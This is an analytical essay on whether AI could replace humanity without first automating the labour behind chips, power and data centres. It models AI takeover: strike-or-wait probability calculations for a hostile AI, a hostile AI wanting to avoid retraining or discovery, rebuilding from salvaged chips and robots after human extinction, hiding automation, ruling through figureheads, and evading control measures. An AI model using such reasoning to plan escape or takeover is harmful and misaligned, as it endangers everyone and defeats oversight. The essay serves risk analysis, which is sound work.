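# Whether AI could replace humanity without first automating human labour

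## What the question asks, and what would count as replacement

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether AI systems could take control of the world from humans, or kill everyone. In many of their scenarios, a very capable AI defeats humanity within days or months, while people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories that the AI depends on. Critics answer that such an AI would destroy what it needs to keep running, so it would have to automate that work first. If the critics are right, the danger of replacement would come later than very capable software, and people would probably see it coming, because a fully automated mining and chip industry would be hard to hide.

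If everyone on Earth died tonight, the computers in a data centre that runs AI systems might not stop at once. But they draw their electricity from a grid, and AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, points out that people run the grid's power plants and help to make replacement parts. GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, also wear out, after about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate. New ones come from a supply chain with only a few key companies at each step, spread across the world, and engineers learn much of the craft from one another on the job. To keep running without people, the data centre would need power, then spare parts, then new chips, and it is not obvious what would supply them.

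Arguments about this question often confuse four outcomes. *Damage* is harm to civilisation, however severe, that leaves people in control of the future. Suppose an AI system blacks out a continent for a month. Many people die, but engineers restart the grid and governments continue to govern.

*Disempowerment* means that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they survive or still work. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* features Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. They discuss a society in which one AI model makes all the high-level decisions and directs people with cameras and earpieces to do the physical work. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live like this. If they accepted it, they would lose control over their future, but they would still be alive and the power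 stations would run as before.

*Extinction* means that every human dies, whether or not any AI survives. An AI that released a pathogen that killed everyone would have caused extinction even if the last data centre lost power a month later because no one was left to run the power plants.

*Replacement* means that AI systems carry on and expand an industrial civilisation of their own with no human help. This is a little wider than the everyday sense of the word, because people could still live at the edges of an automated industry that had spread across a continent, much as wild animals now live beside human industry. Replacement is the outcome in dispute here, and evidence about the other three bears on it only indirectly. For example, an AI's ability to black out a city is evidence about the damage it could do, but doesn't show that it could manufacture a transformer.

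### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives a fairly exact definition of what an AI would need to outlast humanity. It counts a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry and robots that support them, as self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human dropped dead. Having this capacity is different from replacing humanity, because AI systems could in principle be self-sufficient while people were alive and still giving the orders.

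Just to keep running, the AIs would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace the power equipment, the buildings and the machines inside them. To multiply, they might at first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects compression to reach a limit. To keep growing after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that became scarce, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

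Ability alone would not meet the definition. An AI might be able to operate every robot a power grid requires while people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI might not get the robots built in time. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a merit of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee is much less sure. He reported on sidewalk delivery robots that already seemed to work well six years ago, and they are still not everywhere.

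The industry in question is the *AI production stack*, meaning everything that people now use to make and run AI, including mines, chip factories, power, data centres, transport and repair. Its boundary is hard to draw. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, objected that chips and energy do not separate neatly from the rest of the economy, because someone has to mine the ores and organise the logistics. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to do the many niche jobs that nobody has a strong reason to automate one by one. So her definition of self-sufficiency may be clear even though the list of jobs it covers is not settled.

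### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra distinguishes three degrees of automation, starting with an example from farming. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. A sector can therefore rely on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people.

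Write *h* for the share of a sector's output that disappears when the humans leave, and *a* for the share that disappears when the AIs leave. Cotra's thresholds are then:

- *Adequacy*: *h* falls below 100%. The machines bring in some crop by themselves, however poor.
- *Parity*: *a* exceeds *h*. The farm would suffer more from losing its AIs than from losing its people, though people may still be better at many particular jobs.
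- *Supremacy*: *h* drops below zero. Output rises when the people go. Cotra's comparison is chess, where a human partner now only gets in the computer's way.

In every major sector, she writes, *h* has always been 100% and still is.

Adequacy in one sector falls well short of self-sufficiency. An automated mine would still stop if the people who made its drill bits were gone, so every link of the production stack has to work without people at the same time. The stack also has to produce enough. If a GPU lasts five to seven years, as AI Impacts' figure suggests, an AI population would have to replace on average between a seventh and a fifth of its chips each year to maintain its size, assuming the chips are of mixed ages. A stack that produced chips more slowly would still be adequate in Cotra's sense, but the population would shrink until losses matched output or the stack stopped working.

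Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, and she expects research to cross them sooner. The question matters because this order implies a period in which AI systems design their own successors while people still mine the quartz and repair the power lines.

### The labour that AI needs

Whether AI could take over without automating most human labour is a separate question from whether it could do so without automating the labour it needs. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". AI could in principle meet that definition through office work, teaching and medicine, even if no machine could run a quartz mine. An AI civilisation would have no use for hairdressers, nurseries or restaurants, and would need farms only while it depended on people, who have to eat.

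AI thus needs a narrower range of labour than humans now perform, but the last few jobs in that range matter as much as the rest. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave a person to carry parts across or fix the machine when it breaks. An economist would call that nearly full automation, but if no people were left to do the remaining tasks, the work might stop. Those tasks are also scattered and have to be done on site, so if a mine in Chile needs manual work, an AI must have the means to do it there.

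How much labour AI would have to automate also depends on the outcome. An AI that ruled through living workers could leave most of the physical work to them. Cotra suggests weaker milestones on the way to self-sufficiency, based on how many people a given AI population requires and whether those people must be experts or could follow instructions. An AI that only had to preserve its existing machines would have less to do than one that had to expand.

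### How the dispute arose

The older claim is that AI does not need robots to take power. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an AI could act through the internet, money and persuasion. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described defeat by a powerful AI as at least as deadly as the sudden death of everyone on Earth. AI Impacts and others replied in 2023 that such an attack would be suicidal for the AI. This reply is compatible with Ord's claim, because he was writing about control and AI Impacts was writing about the AI's survival after humans are gone. Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, and suggested that full independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. However, its difficulty ratings came from language models such as ChatGPT and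 Gemini, so the estimate is weak evidence. Cotra's essay of January 2026 turned the issue into a milestone that people could forecast.

### How much work AI does at the end of 2026

About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, and the best AI agent can complete about two-fifths of a sample of freelance computer jobs. The first figure comes from a U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share was 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A firm counts whether a chatbot drafted one email or took over a department, so the survey doesn't measure how much work AI does. That amount may be small. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000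 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The freelance figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built on 240 real projects in which human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The top score was 2.5% in October 2025. It had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and 41.3% on 10 November, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The test excludes physical labour, direct dealings with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Its projects are also self-contained, unlike most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are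 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Physical work is further behind. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found, in Census data from the winter of 2025–26, that agriculture, transportation and construction used AI less than the knowledge industries did, and that manufacturing ranked in the lower half. Cotra estimates that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots' control software limits them more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could improve them quickly. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, particularly hands that cannot match human touch, short battery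 life and the cost of constant repairs.

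## The argument that AI must automate first, and the replies to it

The critics' case rests on three premises:

1. AI systems cannot keep running for long, or replace what wears out, without the production stack.
2. The stack stops if its human workers disappear.
3. An AI that sets out to take over the world has long-term goals, and it must survive to pursue them.

The critics conclude that such an AI will not remove humans before it can replace them. This doesn't quite follow, because the conclusion also requires that the AI can safely wait until then. A system that expects people to shut it down next month might attack despite a poor chance of surviving, because it would have no chance if it waited.

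Hardly anyone disputes that AI now depends on the stack and that the stack depends on people. The premise that an advanced AI would have long-term goals is less secure, and AI Impacts is itself unsure of it. But dropping that premise also removes much of the case for expecting an AI to attack humanity. The usual argument, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and security, so AIs with very different goals might all try to take resources away from people. An AI that cared only about finishing today's task would have little reason to preserve itself or to seize the world's power stations. Some risk remains, because people sometimes kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do the same.

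The argument also leaves open how long the AI would need people, which is the subject of much of the later dispute. One reader of the AI Impacts essay objected that a power-seeking AI would obviously need the Earth to stay habitable for humans for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader thought the essay exaggerated the AI's difficulties because it didn't try to solve them from the AI's side.

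### Rehearsal, and whether anyone would object to it

AI Impacts grants that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run a chip industry from books and data, without practice, but thinks the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying. Good robots would not guarantee success either, since most people have hands capable of every manual job in a chip factory but would still need to learn the work.

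A made-up example shows how much practice could matter. Suppose the stack consists of 200 essential processes, and the AI has a 99% chance of getting each one to work in time without help. If the chances are independent, the whole stack works with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If practice raises the chance for each process to 99.9%, the chance for the whole stack rises to about 82%. Real processes are not independent, and an AI could retry some failures, so practice may matter much less than this example suggests. Still, an AI that cared about the distant future would have a strong reason to practise before killing the only people who already knew how to do the work.

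AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising. It is hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its intentions, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. People might even ask an AI to practise, for example by having it design space probes that build copies of themselves from raw materials, a request AI Impacts regards as obviously dangerous.

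Alexey Turchin (2023) reached a similar view in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* by considering what an attacking AI would need. An AI could kill everyone without robots, but it would destroy itself too. It could also rule the world without robots if it enslaved people. To rule a world without humans, however, it would need infrastructure that runs without them, and Turchin expects that people would notice conventional infrastructure of this kind and attack it before it was finished.

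Several commenters on his essay doubted that the AI would have anything to hide. They argued that if an AI could build a data centre that robots maintain, companies would happily buy it and help with whatever the AI couldn't yet do. The automated part of the economy would outgrow the human part and outbid it for land, security services, media influence and lobbying. One commenter compared the result to the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. The villagers could see the fences but had few ways to organise against them. Another commenter thought that people would eventually depend on the robots so heavily that switching them off would harm people almost as much as it harmed the AI.

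I think the commenters are more convincing on this point, but it is a limited one. In their scenario the AI still automates first, as the dependence argument implies. But they undermine the hope that visible automation would serve as a warning. A government that found a secret, fully automated chip factory would probably investigate. It would have less reason to investigate a factory with identical machines that a well-known company had opened with a press release.

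Turchin also sketched a hidden route for a world where neither superintelligence nor molecular machines are possible. The AI first takes over one country and rules it through human figureheads. It then builds robots that build more robots, many of them humanoid so they can operate machinery designed for people. Only then does it attack the rest of humanity. Turchin guesses that the building would take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He also says the robotic economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the present world economy, but he gives no calculation to show that this could happen in a year. He admits that hiding something so large could be difficult, so a lot would have to go right for this route to work.

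### Attacking first and rebuilding afterwards

The strongest objection to the dependence argument is that an AI might attack first, live on what people leave behind, and automate the work later. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses the older scenario in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In the comments, Byrnes and a critic argued about what such an AI could do in a world like today's.

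The critic first argued that many stories of rapid takeover assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence could do without long supply chains. One that needed them would have to acquire chips, robots and power before it could take over. It would also have to stay inside the AI companies' data centres for a time, because nothing outside them could support it, so it would put more effort into subverting its operators than into escaping from them. This matters for *AI control*, the study of how to get useful work from a possibly hostile AI without giving it a chance to do harm. A few years of dependence would give people time to use such methods, but a few weeks might not.

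Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that the AI would have no exotic technology. He still expected it to earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks, hack into nearly every computer in the world, and copy itself widely. It could then get people to release new pandemics and to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, whether by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. If the power grid failed as a result, the AI could rebuild as long as it still had a chip connected to a solar panel and a robot able to build more robots.

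The critic accepted that the cyberattack was plausible but denied that it supported the rest of the story. Hacking would let an AI use existing industry, the critic argued, but an AI that had wrecked that industry would have nothing left to use. The critic expected surviving robots and solar-powered chips to stop working within weeks or months without modern industry to support them. Recovery would then take at least 300 to 3,000 years, the critic thought, because the AI would have little computing power and poorer resources. On this view, the hard part of a takeover is not killing humans but automating enough of the economy that they stop mattering.

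Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human drops dead at once. One AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, survives on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it steers remotely. The robots can repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. Each time they bring back another chip and another panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would fail within weeks or months. He cited long lifetimes for panels and chips, and pointed out that an AI with no source of new chips would keep its old ones cool and free of dust. There would be usable GPUs in houses along every street and, he thought, hundreds of millions more in large data centres.

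He accepted that the AI would need a long time before it could make new chips, but thought it could use a much simpler process than the human industry does. Chip makers now print circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, which is fast but requires some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron beam can draw patterns at least as fine with a much simpler machine, though far more slowly. No company would fill warehouses a kilometre across with millions of these slow machines, because its competitors would undercut it, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might do so.

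The critic answered that power stations would fail within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need them. He conceded that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrician could get round this with car batteries and ordinary wiring. The critic had missed that the AI was independent of the grid and, given that assumption, agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

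This is a real concession, since the critic had earlier expected the survivors to stop within months. But it applies only to a working system that already has power, robots and no living enemies. The table sorts each side's evidence by what it supports: the attack, the collapse of industry, the AI's survival after the collapse, or the rebuilding.

| Side | Evidence | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
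| Byrnes | The biologist Kevin Esvelt's warnings about engineered pandemics | Attack |
| Byrnes | State-backed hacking groups regularly break into one another's systems | Attack |
| Byrnes | Long reported lifetimes for solar panels and GPUs | Survival |
| Byrnes | A $20,000 student-built robot that can vacuum, make coffee and cook; mechanical hands made from common parts | Survival, and the easier parts of rebuilding |
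| Byrnes | Electron-beam machines are simpler than those that print with extreme-ultraviolet light | Rebuilding |
| Critic | A comment by Max Nadeau on an AI-control experiment | Limits on the attack |
| Critic | Two Reddit comments about unattended power stations | Collapse |

Nadeau's comment concerned defences that worked 93% of the time. They would be nearly useless against an attacker who could keep trying without penalty, because ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success. They are much more useful if a single failure exposes the attacker. The critic used this to argue that an AI caught hacking would face serious consequences, and so could not try to hack one computer after another without risk.

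The evidence is weakest for rebuilding. Electron-beam lithography exists, but it covers only one step in making a chip, and neither side cited a case of machines restoring an industry without people. The claim about power grids rests on two Reddit comments, which are poor evidence, but the outcome of the exchange didn't depend on them once Byrnes had specified solar power.

### What the two robots would have to achieve

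Whether the two robots grow into an industry or die out depends on how many working copies each robot makes, on average, before it wears out. Call this number *R*. A generation of *n* robots builds *nR* robots, so after ten generations the original pair has 2*R*¹⁰ descendants in the latest generation. That is about 115 robots if *R* is 1.5, but only 0.2 if *R* is 0.8, which means the line has probably died out.

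Byrnes's argument requires *R* to stay above one. The student-built robot doesn't show that it would, because frying an egg is much easier than making a gearbox, and a robot that builds robots must also find the parts, cut them to size and test the result. One commenter on Turchin's essay suspected that each copy would be clumsier than the last and that the work would wear out the originals, so *R* would decline over time. A factory might provide a thousand surviving robots instead of two. That would give the AI more time and make it less vulnerable to accidents, but if *R* stayed at 0.8, the thousand would still shrink to about a hundred after ten generations.

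But repairs would lengthen each robot's working life, and the AI would learn. The early robots also wouldn't have to make everything, since they could take motors and bearings from cars. I find it plausible that a clever enough AI could keep *R* above one while good salvage lasted. It would have to replace the salvaged parts with new ones before the stock ran out, so Byrnes's claim that the AI would have all the time in the world seems too strong.

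How much computing power the AI needs may matter even more. Byrnes assumes about one chip for each AI of human ability, and the thought experiment works only if that is roughly right. In the discussion of Turchin's essay, one participant supposed instead that steering each robot in real time takes 10,000 high-quality GPUs. Even 100 million salvaged GPUs would then run only 10,000 robots. The GPUs for a single robot would draw several megawatts, so the AI would need a working power plant rather than a rooftop panel. Today's largest models run on many chips, but software may become far more efficient, and Byrnes expects that it will. The critic agreed that efficiency would improve, but thought the outcome would already be decided, one way or the other, by the time a superintelligence could run on personal computers.

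The thought experiment also stipulates that everyone dies at once. A real attack might leave angry survivors while the AI was at its weakest, and a few people with hammers could destroy two robots and a solar panel. An AI could reduce this danger by scattering many such outposts around the world, as Byrnes suggests, or by hiding them. Some commenters on Turchin's essay thought the AI could ignore the survivors if it damaged civilisation so badly that nobody could organise a response. This might be right for an AI with thousands of robots and stockpiles of chips, but for one that starts with two robots, survivors seem likely to be a much larger problem than wear and tear.

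Another reply is that the dependence argument holds today but will weaken every year. An AI needs only one working place to start from, and people keep building solar panels, robots and data centres with their own power supply. An AI in a data centre powered by a nuclear plant next door, for example, might not need the rest of the grid. It would still need the plant's operators, and fuel and spare parts from elsewhere, so independence from the grid is only a small part of independence from people. But each such change shortens the list of things the AI would have to salvage or improvise, so an argument that was sound in 2023 could fail later without any single event marking the change.

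In Byrnes's scenario, the AI still has to automate the production of chips, robots and power equipment, but it does most of this work after humans are gone. Until it succeeds, it depends on an existing stock of these goods, which runs down. If the scenario is possible, replacement can begin before automation but can't be completed without it.

### Bypassing industry with new technology

An AI might also invent something that makes most of the production stack unnecessary. The usual candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described as machines that build things with atomic precision. Machines that could copy themselves from common materials found nearby would need no mines, factories or cargo ships.

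Yudkowsky has offered a version of this as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do. In his scenario, the AI orders biological materials online and gets an unwitting person to carry out a simple laboratory step. This produces a crude molecular factory, which then builds better ones. If this worked, the AI would hardly depend on human workers when it attacked, and the premise that it needs the present production stack would be false.

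According to Turchin, nanotechnology matters so much in these scenarios because it would be invisible until the attack, kill people too quickly for them to retaliate, operate without human help, take only weeks to build, and supply more computing power than ordinary chips. An ordinary robot industry lacks most of these advantages. People can see it and bomb it, and the AI still needs human workers to supply electricity until the industry is complete. Turchin could think of few substitutes for nanotechnology. One was a robot already in every household, but a world with that many robots would have largely automated first. He also observed that many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are both unlikely, and that a scenario requiring both will seem even less likely. Someone who gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent would give the combination 4%.

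A successful bypass would count as self-sufficiency, because Cotra's definition covers a vat of self-copying machinery as well as mines, factories and robots. A bypass is the only way AI could replace humanity without automating most of the work in the present stack.

The best evidence that a bypass is possible comes from biology. A bacterium copies itself from simple nutrients without any supply chain, and a brain computes using materials that come from food and air. Byrnes concluded that someone could in principle grow brain-like computing devices in vats, with robots to tend them and only plants and oxygen as raw materials. This is hard to dispute as a claim about physics, but these designs evolved through an enormous number of parallel trials over billions of years. We can't infer from the existence of brains how long an engineer would need to design a useful substitute, or how many experiments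 would fail along the way.

Drexler's version in particular may take a long time to develop. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recalled that Drexler's designs involved systems of about 10¹⁵ atoms with very low error rates, while laboratory attempts to place single atoms still failed more than 80% of the time. These figures come from memory and deserve little weight, but simple arithmetic shows why error rates matter. If each atom is misplaced with probability *e*, a device of *N* atoms is flawless with probability (1 − *e*)ᴺ. For 10¹⁵ atoms, *e* has to be about one in 10¹⁵ to give even a 37% chance of a flawless device. A design that tolerated or repaired mistakes could work with much less precision, and living cells do repair themselves. Partly for this reason, the commenter thought engineered biology was a more likely route than Drexler's rigid machines, though not an easy way to produce the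 equivalent of large numbers of GPUs.

The main disagreement is over how far intelligence can speed up experiments. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. His critics reply that this doesn't count the years spent developing the program, and that Go is unusually easy for an AI to learn. The rules are known exactly, every game ends with a clear result, and losing does no harm. A program can't do scientific research by playing against itself. To learn how an unfamiliar molecule behaves in a cell, it usually has to make some and test it. Large engineering projects also take many years even when the science is mature. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production.

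The F-35 may be a misleading guide, since human organisations lose much time to meetings, budgets and politics. A society of AIs could think and share results much faster and plan its experiments better. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives some support to the optimists, because it now spares biologists many slow experiments. But it learned from a very large collection of shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nobody has a comparable collection for self-copying factories. I therefore expect AI to shorten the work considerably without removing the need for many rounds of physical trials.

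The critic in the Byrnes exchange thought that any technology able to remove most logistics would take at least a year of real-world experimentation, and named Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares among those who seem to expect it to take less time. A year is a short time for governments, but it is long enough for people to notice strange orders and busy laboratories, and much longer than the days or weeks in some takeover stories. The critic claimed only that nanotechnology would come too late to help an AI that struck soon after becoming superintelligent, not that it is impossible. Byrnes built his own scenario without nanotechnology, which suggests that the case for an early attack doesn't have to rely on it.

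### Strike now or wait

Suppose an AI wants to survive and take over, and can either attack now or wait until machines have automated the stack. The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show what the choice depends on. If the AI attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of defeating humanity. But it then has only a 0.1 chance of surviving the loss of human workers, so its overall chance of success is

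0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

If it waits, it has a 0.5 chance of reaching the later date without people discovering its intentions or replacing it with another model. By then it is stronger, so it has a 0.9 chance of winning, and with an automated stack behind it, a 0.95 chance of surviving afterwards. Its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43.

Waiting is about seven times better. The AI would attack now only if its chance of lasting until the later date fell below 0.06 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.07. These numbers illustrate the dependence argument, which is fairly robust because an AI could think it was very likely to be caught and still prefer to wait.

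But the result is sensitive to the 0.1, which Byrnes disputes. If the AI's chance of rebuilding from salvage is above 0.71, attacking now becomes the better choice, even with every other number unchanged. The two robots therefore affect whether the AI attacks as well as what happens afterwards. An AI that was overconfident about them could start a war that it had no real prospect of surviving.

The length of the wait matters too. Suppose the 0.5 refers to a five-year wait, and the risk of discovery or replacement stays the same from year to year. The AI's chance of lasting ten years would then be 0.25, and its chance of lasting twenty would be about 0.06, which is below the threshold. Anyone who thinks full automation is decades away should therefore be less confident that a hostile AI would wait for it. Slow automation gives the AI more years in which to lose its chance, so it is less reassuring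 than critics sometimes assume.

Rivals would also give an AI a reason to attack early, because another AI might seize the world while it waited. In the example, an early attack would become the better choice only if the rival were more than about 86% likely to get there first (0.5 × 0.14 is about 0.07). That is a high probability, but a race between several advanced systems might reach it. Preventing rivals was one of the two tasks that Byrnes's imagined AI gave its human helpers.

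Retraining can have a similar effect. A company might alter its AI's goals, or replace the AI with a newer model, long before anyone automates quartz mining. Either could be almost as bad for the AI's present goals as destruction. Frequent retraining would therefore make waiting less attractive to a hostile AI, although it would also give people more chances to correct one. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced, so it could still wait.

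An AI that didn't care about surviving would compare only its chances of winning. Those are 0.6 now and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 later, so it would attack now. The dependence argument therefore doesn't apply to such an AI, or to people who used an AI for the same purpose.

The example also assumes that an AI loses everything if it is discovered. People might instead offer a deal that lets an AI safely pursue some of its goals if it admits that they differ from ours. The critic in the Byrnes exchange thought such deals were more likely to work while the AI still depended on people, because it would have more to gain from an agreement.

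After automation, the AI has little reason to keep waiting. In the example, its chance of success once it is ready is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Further preparation could raise this by at most about a sixth, while each additional year would still carry a 13% risk of discovery or replacement. At best, waiting would help for only about one more year.

The example leaves out another option, which is to take control and keep the workers. Suppose an AI could do this now with the same 0.6 chance of winning. Because people would still be running the power stations, its chance of surviving afterwards might be 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its overall chance of success would then be 0.54, which is better than if it waited. The chance of winning may not be the same in both cases, since living people can resist, strike or sabotage the machines. But an AI that could govern people would not have to choose between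 killing them too early and waiting for the robots.

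## How long AI hardware could run without people

Byrnes and his critic disagreed partly about facts engineers can check. If every human died, the public grid would probably fail first, along with most cooling and long-distance networks. Chips would last much longer, but an AI that survived the blackout would have to learn to make new ones before it ran out of old ones.

### Power

A grid stores little energy, so its generators have to match demand second by second. Automatic controls make small corrections, but people schedule the plants, deliver fuel, answer alarms, repair lines after storms and restart whatever has shut down. When too little power reaches the grid, the frequency of its alternating current drops, and if it drops too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage. The generators still running then carry more of the load, so a few failures can spread across a region.

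In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una estimated how long each kind of power plant would run if its staff vanished. Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms, was answering a newspaper reader's question about a zombie film. The estimates are informal but more specific than the Reddit comments that Byrnes's critic relied on.

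| Plant | Likely running time without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Nobody pushes coal from the pile to the bunkers, which hold about 8 to 24 hours' worth; a critical alarm needs an answer every 1 to 3 hours |
| Gas, with a steam unit | A day or two | More controls and moving parts than a simple turbine |
| Gas, simple turbine | Up to about three days | Pipelines in most regions lose pressure within 1 to 3 days |
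| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that requires an operator; the fuel itself lasts about 500 days |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure; the reservoir often holds weeks or months of water |

A plant that could run by itself for a week may still go down on the first day, because a collapsing grid shuts down healthy plants too. Una guessed that the United States and Canada would have scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and be dark almost everywhere within 24. After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still have power. National Geographic also expected fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day if nobody supplied them with fuel. Una was writing when coal produced about half of American electricity. Coal now produces much less and gas produces more, which might keep the power on for some hours longer, but probably not weeks.

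The critic's "days to two weeks" is therefore about right for the public grid, and if anything too long. But an AI might still have electricity in some places. Una expected power to last for a while in a few rural areas near dams and at some small wind and solar installations.

Preparation would also make the power last much longer. Una described a slower disaster in which operators had time to split the grid into islands, cut off nonessential customers and disable alarms that might shut plants down unnecessarily. Coal plants would then have 45 to 60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants might run for a year, and dams until some essential part wore out. An AI that had already broken into the control systems could do much of this switching itself. It couldn't move coal or replace a bearing without machines on site, so dams would suit it best. An AI that prepared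 might keep a few dams running for years, rather than losing nearly all its power in a day by letting everything crash.

### Cooling and networks

When the grid fails, a data centre usually runs on batteries for several minutes and then on diesel generators, which commonly have fuel for one to three days. The cooling system needs this power too, because a large data centre turns many megawatts of electricity into heat. If the pumps and fans stop, the machines overheat within minutes and shut down. A long blackout would therefore stop the computing but leave most of the hardware in working order.

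Cooling systems rarely fail while people maintain them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classified 678 interruptions to a training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributed only two to the cooling system. That figure doesn't show how well the pumps would work after five years without new filters or seals. A small site is easier to cool, since a single GPU needs little more than a fan and clean air.

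Networks inside a data centre also seem fairly durable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between its servers and their nearest switches failed each month. At that rate, about 87% of the links would still work after 20 years without repairs. The switches had critical errors or crashed at a similar rate, although a restart fixes many crashes.

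The networks between sites would fail much sooner, because long-distance fibre routes depend on powered equipment along the way. Copies of an AI in different cities might lose contact within days unless they had prepared radio links with their own power. They could still work separately, but a group with plenty of chips could not easily help a group with a working dam.

### How fast chips fail

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, while Byrnes cites reports of decades. The shorter figure may reflect how soon owners replace GPUs rather than how long GPUs can run. Owners often replace working computers on a schedule because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Microsoft, for example, planned to replace all the servers in an unattended data centre about every five years, even though it expected few of them to fail in that time. If an AI couldn't buy new chips,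 only the time until the old ones failed would matter.

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch. It reports 3,093 memory failures and 1,127 cases in which a GPU lost its connection to the rest of the computer, so about 22% failed in one of these two ways. If every GPU had run for the full seven years, about 3.5% would have failed each year. The true rate was higher, because operators removed thousands of working GPUs before the end.

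Earlier work had traced both kinds of GPU failure on Titan to faulty resistors on the circuit boards, and many of the failures came after about three and a half years. Only a few GPUs from a newer batch failed, and they followed a different pattern. A skilled repairer might have saved some of the "dead" GPUs by replacing a resistor.

Heat also seems to affect how long GPUs last. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), GPUs in the top cage of each Titan cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage, and earlier work had linked the machine's failures to how well it shed heat. This gives some support to Byrnes's claim that an AI could make its chips last longer by keeping them cool, but doesn't show how much longer.

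Titan's GPUs are old, and modern AI chips draw far more power. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day period in which Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs. GPU problems caused about 246 (58.7%) of the 419 unexpected interruptions. If each of those problems had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 10% a year. The real loss was probably lower, since a restart clears many faults.

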